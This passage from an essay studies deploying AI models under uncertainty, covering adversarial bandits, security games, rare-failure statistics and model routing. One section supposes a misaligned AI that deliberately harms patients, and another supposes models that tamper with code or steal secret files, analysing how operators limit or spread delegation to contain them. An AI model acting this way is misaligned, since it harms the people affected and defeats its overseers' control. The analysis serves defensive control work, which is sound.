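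EXP3 has the same trouble with severe failures as UCB1, because its bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. If a loss can reach $100,000, the bound is about $118 a task over a million tasks, while always using model B would cost $0.51 a task. EXP3's loss estimates can also vary widely, because a model that is given one task in 100 has each of its losses multiplied by 100.

### When the operator sees what the opponent did

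After a task is done, the operator often finds out what kind it was; for example, an auditor may discover that an invoice was doctored. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) studies how to use this information when the table of losses is fixed but unknown.

They adapt UCB1 by giving each pairing of a model with a type of task its own score. The algorithm fills in the table with these optimistic scores, solves the game as if they were the true losses and uses the resulting mix for the next task. With K models and m types of task, its regret relative to the minimax value is at most

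1 + 2√(m K T ln(2 m K T²))

For two models, two types and a million tasks, that is about 0.022 per task on a scale from 0 to 1. With 500 types of task it rises to about 0.38 per task, which guarantees very little. An open-ended task space therefore weakens this method much as it weakens the others. EXP3's bound doesn't depend on the number of types, but O'Donoghue and colleagues found that EXP3 did considerably worse in their tests on small games.

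Thompson sampling, which worked well for Microsoft's machines, can fail completely against an informed opponent. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove this with a game that has two types of task. The example below restates their game in terms of AI models.

- Model I gains or loses 1 on the first type, and the operator considers both equally likely. On the second type, it neither gains nor loses.
- Model J neither gains nor loses on the first type and loses 1 on the second.
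- In truth, Model I gains 1 on the first type. The attacker knows this and only ever sends the second.

Before each task, Thompson sampling draws a guess about Model I. Half the time the guess is a gain, and the algorithm picks Model I, which loses nothing. The other half, the guess is a loss, and the algorithm splits the work evenly between the models as a hedge. Model J therefore gets a quarter of all tasks and loses 1 on each. Because the first type of task never arrives, the algorithm never gets evidence that the guess of a loss is wrong, and after a million tasks it has lost about 250,000.

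K-learning, another algorithm that O'Donoghue and colleagues adapted, is always optimistic, so it always uses Model I and loses nothing, even though it never finds out the truth either. Randomly drawn guesses are sometimes pessimistic, and an opponent can profit from that without revealing anything.

### Learning what an attacker wants

Minimax choice assumes an attacker who wants whatever hurts the operator most, but real attackers have their own goals. A thief may care about payment details and ignore the marketing copy, so the operator could use a cheap model for the copy and a better one for payments.

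Security agencies have long used this idea. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with limited resources commits to protecting each target with some probability, and the attacker observes these probabilities and then attacks the target that suits them best. The US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshal Service and the Los Angeles Airport Police have all planned patrols this way.

In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose applying such games to deploying language models. The targets are tasks, such as writing code or processing sensitive data, and the limited resource is the capacity of the available models. An attack may be a malicious prompt or a failure in the worst possible place. They don't offer an algorithm, and they call learning the losses while choosing the strategy a key challenge, for much the same reasons that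 failure payoffs are hard to learn.

Researchers on security games have solved simpler versions of this problem. In *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) consider a single attacker whose payoffs the defender doesn't know. The defender does know the targets, the available resources and their own payoffs, and sees which target the attacker chooses each time.

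*Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (2018), a later survey by the same researchers, gives a small example of how much a defender can learn from one attack. There are two targets and one guard. The attacker either values both targets equally or wants only the first. The defender guards the first target two thirds of the time and the second target the rest. An attacker who values both will attack the second, because it is guarded less often, while one who wants only the first will still attack the first, so the defender knows after one attack which kind of attacker they face.

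With more targets and no list of possible attackers, the search takes longer. Every protection strategy leads the attacker to some target, so the strategies divide into regions, one for each target. Within a region the defender's payoff is easy to optimise, and the defender can find the region's edges by changing the protection probabilities slightly and watching whether the attacker switches targets. The algorithm begins with the targets it has seen the attacker choose and leaves the others almost unprotected. If the attacker then hits a new target, the defender has found a new region to search.

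The number of attacks needed grows at most like n^6.5 for n targets, times a factor that depends on the precision required. For ten targets, n^6.5 is about three million. The true number may be far smaller, but each observation is a real attack. Blum and colleagues accept that learning from attacks may be questionable against terrorists, but consider it reasonable against smugglers. Similarly, a company deploying an AI model can reasonably learn from people who trick its chatbot into giving discounts, but probably not from people who want help making a weapon.

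The 2018 survey includes a case where even one observation costs too much. Losing the first target now costs the defender $100,000, and losing the second costs $1. The attacker is equally likely to value the first target twice as much as the second or to value both the same.

- Guarding the first target 60% of the time would reveal the attacker's type at once. But half the time the attacker goes for the first target, which is unguarded 40% of the time, so the expected loss from this single test is about $20,000.
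- Guarding it just over two thirds of the time sends both kinds of attacker to the second target, at an expected loss of about 67 cents.
- Knowing that the attacker values both equally would reduce that loss to about 50 cents.

Knowing which attacker it faces is worth about 17 cents a round to the defender, and only half the time, so the test would take roughly 240,000 rounds to recover its cost. Over fewer rounds, the defender does better to skip the test and assume the more dangerous attacker.

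*Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) allows a different attacker each time. An adversary chooses the sequence of attackers from a known list of k types, and the defender knows every type's payoffs. The defender's regret is the difference between its total payoff and what the best fixed mix of protection would have earned against the same sequence, given how each attacker would have responded to that mix.

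If the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack, regret grows roughly like √(T n² k ln(nk)). If the defender sees only which target was hit, it grows roughly like T^(2/3) × nk, with a small logarithmic factor. With ten targets (n), five types (k) and a million attacks (T), and ignoring constants, the average regret is about 0.04 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, where payoffs run from −1 to 1. So identifying attackers helps a great deal. *Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026) offers a more efficient algorithm for an unknown sequence of attackers. Balcan and colleagues also prove that with no limit on the number of types, regret can grow in proportion to T. The defender therefore needs a list of possible types, and someone who runs a public chatbot is unlikely to have a complete one.

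These methods also assume that attackers always take the best target available at the time, but a patient attacker can pretend to want something else. According to Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, this normally leads the defender to learn the minimax strategy, which the defender could have computed without observing anyone. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) notes that this result doesn't carry over to Stackelberg games in general. Gan and colleagues have the defender commit in advance to a policy for reacting to whatever they learn. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, instead use learning methods that tolerate some misleading responses.

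### Delegating to a model of unknown alignment

When the model may be the opponent, the operator can limit what the model decides and what it knows. Fudenberg and Liang work out how much each limit helps, using the example of an AI that selects patients for a treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient benefits and −1 if the patient is harmed, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The hospital knows what share of each group would benefit. It decides how many patients to treat and what information to give the AI, and the AI picks the patients.

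The AI is either aligned and picks the patients who will benefit most, or misaligned and picks those who will be harmed most. The hospital doesn't know which. Without assigning a probability to either case, it gives weight w to the worst-case payoff and 1 − w to the best-case payoff. In one example, 4/9 of the patients in a group would benefit, and w is 5/8.

| Design | Best case | Worst case | Weighted payoff |
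|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full information, treat 4/9 of patients | 4/9 | −4/9 | −1/9 |
| Restricted information, treat 1/6 of patients | 1/6 | −1/18 | 1/36 |

With full information, an aligned AI treats exactly the patients who benefit, and a misaligned one treats the same number of patients who don't. Treating fewer people reduces the best-case gain and the worst-case loss equally. Fudenberg and Liang call the set of best available combinations of best-case and worst-case outcomes the risk-reward frontier. With full information, it is a straight line on which each extra unit of best-case gain worsens the worst case by one unit.

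Restricting the AI's information changes the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. In the last row, the hospital chooses the data so that the AI can identify patients who will certainly benefit, but can't find any whose chance of benefiting is below one third. A misaligned AI that treats a sixth of the group must help at least a third of those it treats. The hospital's payoff is then at worst 1/18 − 2/18, or −1/18, so it gains three units in the best case for each one it risks.

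The rule reverses in groups where most patients benefit. The hospital would treat everyone in these groups by default, so it uses the AI to find the exceptions. It should let the AI identify patients the treatment will clearly harm, but limit how well the AI can identify those who will clearly benefit.

The frontier also shows where to delegate first. Suppose the treatment helps 4/9 of younger patients, 7/10 of middle-aged ones and 1/10 of the oldest. As the hospital becomes more cautious, it stops using the AI for the oldest group first, then for the middle-aged, and last for the young. The order depends on how far each rate is from one half, the point at which treating and not treating are equally good. Not treating is already the right choice for nine in ten of the oldest patients, so the AI could improve few of those decisions and worsen many.

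A company could apply the same idea to refunds by fixing how many requests a model may approve and withholding details that would help it pick out the fraudulent ones. The main difficulty is knowing what a capable model can infer from the remaining data. Fudenberg and Liang let the designer limit the information in any way, and they acknowledge that they haven't derived these limits from actual data. Their analysis also assumes a single decision and an AI that is either completely aligned or completely misaligned.

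### Spreading work over several models

An operator with several models, none of them fully trusted, can also divide the work among them. That makes it less likely that every model in use is bad and more likely that at least one is. Which matters more depends on how danger grows with the share of work that bad models do. A simple way to describe this is the danger function

danger = s^η

where s is that share, from 0 to 1, and a danger of 1 means certain catastrophe. The exponent η (the Greek letter eta) sets the shape.

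If η is above 1, a few bad models do little harm, and the danger rises steeply only when they handle most of the tasks. This fits cases where one good model can stop the bad ones, for instance by reporting that they have tampered with the code. If η is below 1, most of the danger comes with the first bad model. This fits cases where one bad model can cause the harm alone, for instance by stealing a secret file.

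Suppose that each of two models is bad with a probability of 0.2, independently of the other. In an even mix, both are bad with a probability of 0.04, and exactly one is bad with a probability of 0.32. The expected danger is therefore

0.04 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.5^η

With a single model, it is 0.2 for any η. The last column gives the same calculation for ten such models with equal shares.

| η | One model | Two models | Ten models |
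|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

When η is 2, adding a second model can help even if it is less trustworthy than the first. An even split is better than using the first model alone as long as the probability that the second is bad is below about 43%. When η is 0.5, adding equally trusted models increases the danger, and ten are about twice as dangerous as one.

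The benefit also depends on the two models being good or bad independently of each other. If they are always good or bad together, the danger is 0.20 for any mix. Models trained on similar data may well share their faults.

It is hard to see how anyone could measure η before a catastrophe, and its value probably differs between tasks. An operator could reasonably use a mix of models for tasks where they check one another's work, such as code review, but give only one model access to passwords.

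Strict minimax choice gives a different answer because it doesn't account for how likely each case is. If all the models might be bad, the worst case is 1 for every mix, so all mixes tie. If at most one of the two is bad, the worst case is 1 for a single model and 0.5^η for an even mix, so mixing is always the minimax choice, even when η is 0.5.

### What caution costs

One objection to choosing for the worst case is that most tasks come from people who want the model to succeed. If 90% of invoices are plain, G loses $1.30 per invoice on average, while the minimax mix loses $2.50. Over a million invoices, the mix costs the operator an extra $1.2 million to protect against an attacker who may not exist. For any fixed share of doctored invoices, one of the two models alone does at least as well as the mix. The mix is therefore worth using only if the share is unknown or likely to change in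 response to what the operator does.

O'Donoghue and colleagues measured this loss in simulated games where the learner had ten actions, each with five possible outcomes. In one version, the outcomes were random and their probabilities changed every 50 rounds. In the other, an opponent who knew all the rewards and the learner's current probability of choosing each action picked the worst outcome for the learner every round. These are the average rewards per round over 1,000 rounds.

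| Algorithm | Nature chooses | Opponent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UCB | 1.27 | −1.71 |
| EXP3 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| UCB for games | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| K-learning for games | 0.94 | 0.42 |

The objection is right about ordinary conditions. When nobody was working against it, K-learning earned 26% less than ordinary UCB, though it had a negative reward in only 0.7% of rounds, compared with 14.1% for ordinary UCB. Against the opponent, ordinary UCB lost in every round. If these averages carry over to a mixture of the two conditions, K-learning earns more once the opponent is active in more than about 14% of rounds. That opponent is stronger than most real attackers, who don't know the table, so the true threshold is probably higher.

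Operators can reduce the cost by ruling out cases they have good reason to exclude. If past records and checks on suppliers make it certain that at least 60% of invoices are plain, G's worst case falls to $2.20. No mix has a lower worst case, so the minimax choice becomes G alone. Fudenberg and Liang's weighting is another compromise that lets the operator give up some protection for a better result when things go well.

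Minimax choice can become useless if the operator rules out too few possibilities. If the table includes a third kind of invoice on which G and H both lose $1,000, every mix of the two has a worst case of $1,000, however rare such invoices are. If the operator can abstain for $3, the minimax choice is then to abstain from every invoice forever. The result depends heavily on which disasters the operator includes in the table, and disasters nobody has thought of don't affect it.

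Algorithms can also adapt to the conditions they meet. EXP3 does this to some extent by exploiting weak opponents. In rock-paper-scissors against someone who plays scissors 60% of the time, it moves towards always playing rock, while UCB for games keeps playing each option a third of the time. EXP3 wins more until the opponent switches to paper, then loses heavily while it relearns.

"Best of both worlds" algorithms guarantee regret that grows roughly like ln T if each model has a fixed average loss, as with UCB1, and roughly like √T if an opponent sets the losses, as with EXP3, so an operator doesn't have to decide in advance whether anyone is attacking. One approach is to assume fixed averages at first, keep testing whether the results fit that assumption, and switch permanently to a method like EXP3 if they don't. The guarantees still require a known limit on the loss from a single task,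 and with a limit of $100,000 they are as weak for models A and B as those of UCB1 and EXP3.

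## Whether rare and severe failures can be learned from use

Every method described so far has trouble with model B, whose severe failures happen once in 200,000 tasks and cost $100,000 each. An operator can still calculate how little evidence a record with no severe failures provides, and how long the record would have to be to provide enough.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails severely with probability p on each task, independently of the others. The chance of n tasks in a row without a severe failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

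(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. If the model's failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate and call the shortcut the rule of three.

After 10,000 clean tasks, the upper bound on B's rate of severe failures is 3 in 10,000. If each failure costs $100,000, severe losses could be as high as $30 a task, which is 60 times B's true figure of 50 cents and 300 times A's total cost. The record gives no reason to think B is anywhere near this bad, but it can't rule it out.

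By the same rule, an operator would have to run 3 × 200,000 = 600,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of B's severe failures, which would take five years at 10,000 tasks a month. Over that many tasks, the operator should expect three severe failures and $300,000 in severe losses. Stopping at the first failure would reduce the expected loss to about $95,000, but the operator could estimate the rate only roughly from a single failure.

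### Lessons from safety-critical software

Aviation engineers have faced this problem with flight software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour missions. Software that just meets this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

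Engineers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input was 98% with one bug removed and 0.08% with six removed. On that trend, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find.

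Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean run says about the future. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of another t hours without failure after t₀ clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. To have an even chance of running for a billion more, it must first run for a billion hours without failure. By the same formula, a model that has completed 10,000 tasks without a severe failure has only about a 1% chance of completing the next million without one.

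Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair may introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how bad that fault could be. A strict operator would therefore restart the count after every fix. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, also notes that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate by statistical testing.

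Butler and Finelli describe an exception for software that can be tested much faster than it is used, which matters more for language models than for aircraft. If software receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to see a failure at the required rate after 1.3 years instead of a million. A flight computer handles ten inputs a second, so testing it this way is no faster than real use. An operator with 10,000 tasks a month can run many copies of a model in parallel and finish 600,000 test tasks in days. The hard parts are then checking the results, which Butler and Finelli say often takes longer than producing them, and finding test tasks that resemble the real ones.

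### How far driverless cars have got

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were safe. They used the rates of deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes caused by human drivers in the United States.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
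| Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles again come from the rule of three, as 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles in the last row. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars.

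The third row reflects a general rule that estimating a failure rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires seeing about 96 failures, however rare they are. To see that many with model B, an operator would have to run 19 million tasks and lose $9.6 million to severe failures, which is far more than the estimate could save.

Since then, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has driven enough miles to answer part of the question. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The approximate counts below are calculated from the crash reductions it publishes.

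| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Death alone | not compared | not compared | unknown |

The rarer an outcome is, the longer it takes to get an answer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a comparison after 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. At today's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 1.5 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance, too few for a comparison. Over 271.3 million miles they would have had 58, while the automated cars had 3, a difference far too large to be luck. Establishing this took much less driving than Kalra and Paddock's last row might suggest, because the improvement was much larger than 20%.

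A count of zero can be misleading when few failures were expected. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes in Los Angeles and about 1.9 in Atlanta. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had no serious crashes only about once in 20,000 times in Los Angeles, but 15% of the time in Atlanta.

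Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test them separately, so it counts them together with serious injuries. Its total is now close to 275 million miles. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026 include one death, of a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle.

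With one event instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7. Even if this was the only death, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the national rate of 1.09. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes motorways and rural roads. Waymo reported in June 2026 that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million miles a week, driving Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles would take about 42 years.

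These are the company's own figures, but it has published the underlying data, and its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed papers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* describes a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million driverless miles. It found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. In Austin, Waymo's rate for such crashes was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

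So use can reveal the rate of some severe failures, if the fleet is large and the failures are not too rare. Waymo's advantage over human drivers was greatest for the worst crashes it could measure, so its record on minor crashes was, if anything, too pessimistic a guide to severe ones. Model B's record on minor failures was too optimistic a guide. Nobody could have known from the minor failures alone whether they would overstate or understate the risk of severe ones.

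### When a few losses dominate

It helps to estimate the frequency and cost of severe failures separately. The operator can estimate frequency by counting failures, and can often estimate cost from other evidence, such as court awards or past mistakes by staff, because a payment to the wrong account costs much the same whether a model or an employee makes it.

Measuring only how often failures happen can miss how severe they are. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage insurance claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. One catastrophic claim would barely change these percentages, but it could cost more than all the others combined.

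Suppose an operator has recorded 20 severe failures. Nineteen cost $20,000 each, and one led to a lawsuit that cost $1.62 million. The average is $100,000, but it would be $20,000 without the lawsuit. Another 20 failures might include no lawsuits or three. Researchers call losses like these heavy-tailed, and there are two common ways to stop one loss from dominating an estimate of the average.

A truncated mean leaves out losses above a limit, and the limit rises as the record grows. The median-of-means method divides the record into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. One enormous loss can distort only one group's average. *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024) gives a formula for the number of groups, which comes to 30 for 95% confidence, and notes that no other estimator can have a much smaller guaranteed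 error.

*Bandits with heavy tail* (2012) puts such estimates into an algorithm like UCB1. The margin of error then depends on how widely losses typically vary, and no longer on the largest possible loss. For model B the standard deviation, the usual measure of this variation, is

√(100,000² / 200,000) ≈ $224

After 10,000 tasks with each model, UCB1's margin was about $4,450. Using $224 in place of $100,000 reduces it to about $10, leaving out constants. But A and B differ by only 41 cents a task, and the margin doesn't shrink to that until each model has handled about ten million tasks.

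The estimate can also mislead. Suppose B's 10,000 tasks included ten ordinary failures and one severe one. When the operator divides the tasks into 30 groups, at most 11 groups contain any loss, so the median of the group averages is zero. The ordinary average of the same record would be $10.01, and the true figure is $0.51. The median-of-means estimate is stable because the severe failure, the only evidence of the danger, has no effect on it. The guarantee still holds, because zero is within $10 of the true figure, but an operator who looked at the estimate without that margin would think B was perfect.

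How fast these algorithms learn depends on how heavy the tail is. *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) describes the tail with a number ε (the Greek letter epsilon), such that the average of the losses raised to the power 1 + ε is finite. For ε between 0 and 1, the error after n losses shrinks like

(1/n)^(ε/(1+ε))

Regret over T tasks therefore grows like T × (1/T)^(ε/(1+ε)), or T^(1/(1+ε)), leaving out constants and logarithms.

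| ε | Regret grows like | After a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (finite variance) | T^0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | T^0.67 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | T^0.91 | 285,000 |

Heavy-tailed losses with finite variance are thus no worse in the long run than the small, bounded losses that UCB1 assumes, but the constants still matter. For A and B over a million tasks, multiplying $224 by √(K T ln T) and dividing by T gives about $1.18 a task. That is more than the 41 cents at stake, so even this guarantee doesn't help at that scale.

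As ε approaches zero, the exponent approaches 1 and the average regret stops shrinking. The bound can't hold beyond that point because regret compares average losses, and if a model's average loss is infinite, the estimates have no finite value to converge to. The median loss would still exist, but it doesn't measure the total loss an operator bears.

To set the margin, the operator also has to know roughly how heavy the tail is. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) studies algorithms that don't need this information in advance. For failures as rare as B's, the operator would have difficulty learning the tail's heaviness from use, since a record without severe failures provides almost no evidence of how large they can be.

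### What prior evidence adds

Operators usually start with some evidence, such as test results or knowledge of how the developer trained the model. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this evidence without claiming to know more than it shows. The operator states only one belief, for example 90% confidence that the severe-failure rate is at most 1 in 10 million. The method then assumes the worst case for the remaining 10%.

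After n clean tasks, the expected failure rate is approximately

[0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × q × (1 − q)ⁿ] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ]

where q is the failure rate in the 10% of cases where the operator is wrong. The method picks the q that makes the result highest. A very high q does little damage because the model would almost certainly have failed already, and a very low q does little damage because such a model hardly ever fails. For 10,000 tasks the worst value is about 1 in 9,600. The expected failure rate is then about 4 in a million, so severe losses come to about $0.40 a task.

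An operator who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely would estimate a severe failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 from the same record, or an expected loss of $10 a task. That is 25 times the estimate that uses the prior evidence. A model with B's ordinary failures is better than A only if its expected loss from severe failures is below 9 cents a task. Bringing the expected loss that low takes about 49,000 clean tasks with the 90% belief and about 1.1 million without it.

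This large saving depends entirely on the 90%. B itself has a 78% chance of completing 49,000 tasks without a severe failure, so an operator who was wrongly confident in B would probably end up choosing it, even if they made no mistakes in the calculation.

Such confidence is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini show that if n earlier products of the same process have all met a standard, and one starts with no opinion, the chance that the next will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight therefore justify 90% confidence in the next model. But somebody must first have shown that each of the eight earlier models fails severely at most once in 10 million tasks, which takes 30 million tasks per model without a severe failure. Littlewood and Strigini also found that short tests barely change a strong belief. Someone who wants to conclude, after only a thousand hours of testing,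 that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure must have believed nearly that before the test began.

### How the four views read the evidence

Waymo's record is probably the best evidence for learning from deployment. Its cars had few serious crashes, which test-driving alone could not have shown before the service started. Waymo also cites a RAND modelling study in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. However, few operators of language models have experience comparable to Waymo's 271 million miles, and many severe failures are harder to notice than a crash.

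One argument for estimating failure rates before release is that testing costs less. If a test task costs one cent, 600,000 of them cost $6,000, while giving B that many real tasks would cause $300,000 in expected severe losses. Extrapolating from risk scores might reduce the number of test tasks needed if the rarest prompts follow the same pattern as the others.

Waymo has used simulation in this way to study fatal crashes. It reconstructed crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about a kind of harm that is still too rare to measure on the road. But the test covers only crashes that human drivers have had, and software may cause other kinds.

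The rule of three also supports refusing to explore where harm may be irreparable, because a record without failures never brings the upper bound on the failure rate to zero. An operator that would go bankrupt after one failure can't collect 96 failures. But if Waymo kept its cars off the road, many of its passengers would ride with human drivers, who have serious crashes more often.

An operator who chooses for the worst case would treat the $30 bound as the true value and keep using A. Like Conservative UCB, this approach would exclude a new model even if it never failed severely. Even a much longer record without severe failures would do little to reassure this operator, because the rule of three assumes that tasks keep arriving in the same way, and an attacker can change how they arrive.

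### What would settle the matter

The amount of evidence needed depends on what a severe failure costs and how much severe loss the operator can accept per task. If the limit is b dollars a task and each severe failure costs c, the failure rate must be below b/c. By the rule of three, showing this takes 3c/b tasks with no severe failure. Showing that the rate is too high takes far fewer tasks. If the rate were below b/c, the chance of any severe failure in the first 0.05c/b tasks would be no more than about 5%, so a failure that early is strong evidence that the model is too dangerous.

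With the limit of 9 cents that would make a model like B better than A, the figures are as follows.

| Cost of a severe failure | Clean tasks needed to accept the model | Time at 10,000 tasks a month | One failure within this many tasks rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 33,000 | 3 months | 570 |
| $100,000 | 3.3 million | 28 years | 57,000 |
| $10 million | 333 million | 2,800 years | 5.7 million |

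B has about a 25% chance of failing severely in its first 57,000 tasks. If its first severe failure comes later, the record is ambiguous, and B would have to complete about 5.3 million tasks in total without a second one to be judged acceptable. But an operator doesn't need 95% certainty to stop using a model. After one severe failure in 200,000 tasks, the best estimate of the loss is 50 cents a task, and A is available for 10 cents.

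Most operators can't collect enough tasks through their own use to reach the last two rows. A thousand operators who pooled their records could collect 3.3 million clean tasks in about ten days, provided they used the same model for similar work. Reducing the harm from a failure may be easier than learning its rate. If B's severe failures are mistaken payments, and the bank refuses any payment above $1,000 that a person hasn't approved, the operator moves from the second row to the first, where three months of clean work would be enough.

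## Whether evidence carries over between tasks and models

Pooling the records of a thousand operators helps only if their tasks are similar enough for one operator's failures to predict another's. A single operator has the same problem on a smaller scale, across its own tasks and models. If it uses ten models on 1,000 kinds of task, it has 10,000 pairings to check. By the rule of three, showing that a model fails on fewer than 1% of tasks of one kind takes 300 tasks without a failure. Checking every pairing separately would therefore take 3 million tasks, or 25 years at 10,000 tasks a month. Even then, the operator would have no record for any new kind of task that came up.

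Operators therefore have to assume that models fail similarly on similar tasks, and use results on old tasks to judge new ones. How much they can learn this way depends on how they measure similarity.

### The price of each extra feature

Liaw and Plaut's trusted region relies on an assumption of this kind, that the expected loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between tasks (Lipschitz continuity). Suppose d features describe each task, all features and losses range from 0 to 1, and L is 1. An operator can then learn as follows.

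1. Cut each feature's range into pieces of width w. This divides the tasks into 1/wᵈ cells.
2. Run a separate bandit algorithm in each cell. Regret in a cell grows like the square root of the number of tasks there, which adds up to about √(T/wᵈ) over all the cells.
3. Accept that tasks in the same cell differ a little. Treating them alike costs up to about w per task, or wT in total.
4. Choose w so that these two costs are equal, which gives w = T^(−1/(d+2)).

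Total regret then grows like

T^((d+1)/(d+2))

and the average per task shrinks like T^(−1/(d+2)). For a million tasks, leaving out constants, the results are as follows.

| Features that matter (d) | Cells | Tasks per cell | Average regret per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 19,000 | 52 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 285,000 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

An average regret of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 guarantees almost nothing. With 20 features, reducing it to 0.03 would take about 10³³ tasks, and no algorithm can guarantee a faster rate from Lipschitz continuity alone. LinUCB learns faster because it makes the much stronger assumption that the loss is a weighted sum of the features.

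Some evidence suggests that only a few features matter for average quality. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) analyses an 84 × 133 table of models' public benchmark scores. Two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark reproduce most of the variation, so a few tests can predict much of a model's scorecard. But the predictions are unreliable for a model unlike any other in the table, and a model's average score on a benchmark is a poor guide to how it performs on the hardest questions.

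Failures may depend on details that barely affect an average. A total of "1.200" on an invoice means 1,200 in Germany and 1.2 in the United States. Unless the features used to compare invoices include the supplier's country, two invoices can look almost identical but lead to very different losses.

### Routers on unfamiliar tasks

Many routers compare requests by meaning. They turn each request into a list of numbers, called a semantic embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A nearest-neighbour router then finds, say, the 100 most similar past requests, averages each model's results on them, and picks the model with the best average after deducting its price.

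Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, tested whether this works for new kinds of task. They used two collections of recorded answers, RouterBench with seven families of tasks and SPROUT with six. The families include school mathematics, programming and science questions. They removed one family at a time, gave the router the rest as its records, and tested it on the missing family. They compared the router with always using the single model that had done best on the other families.

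The scores below are quality minus weighted price, averaged over 13 different weights on price.

| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Nearest neighbours by meaning | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Weighted families by meaning | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |
| Nearest neighbours by a model's internal state | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| Weighted families by a model's internal state | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |

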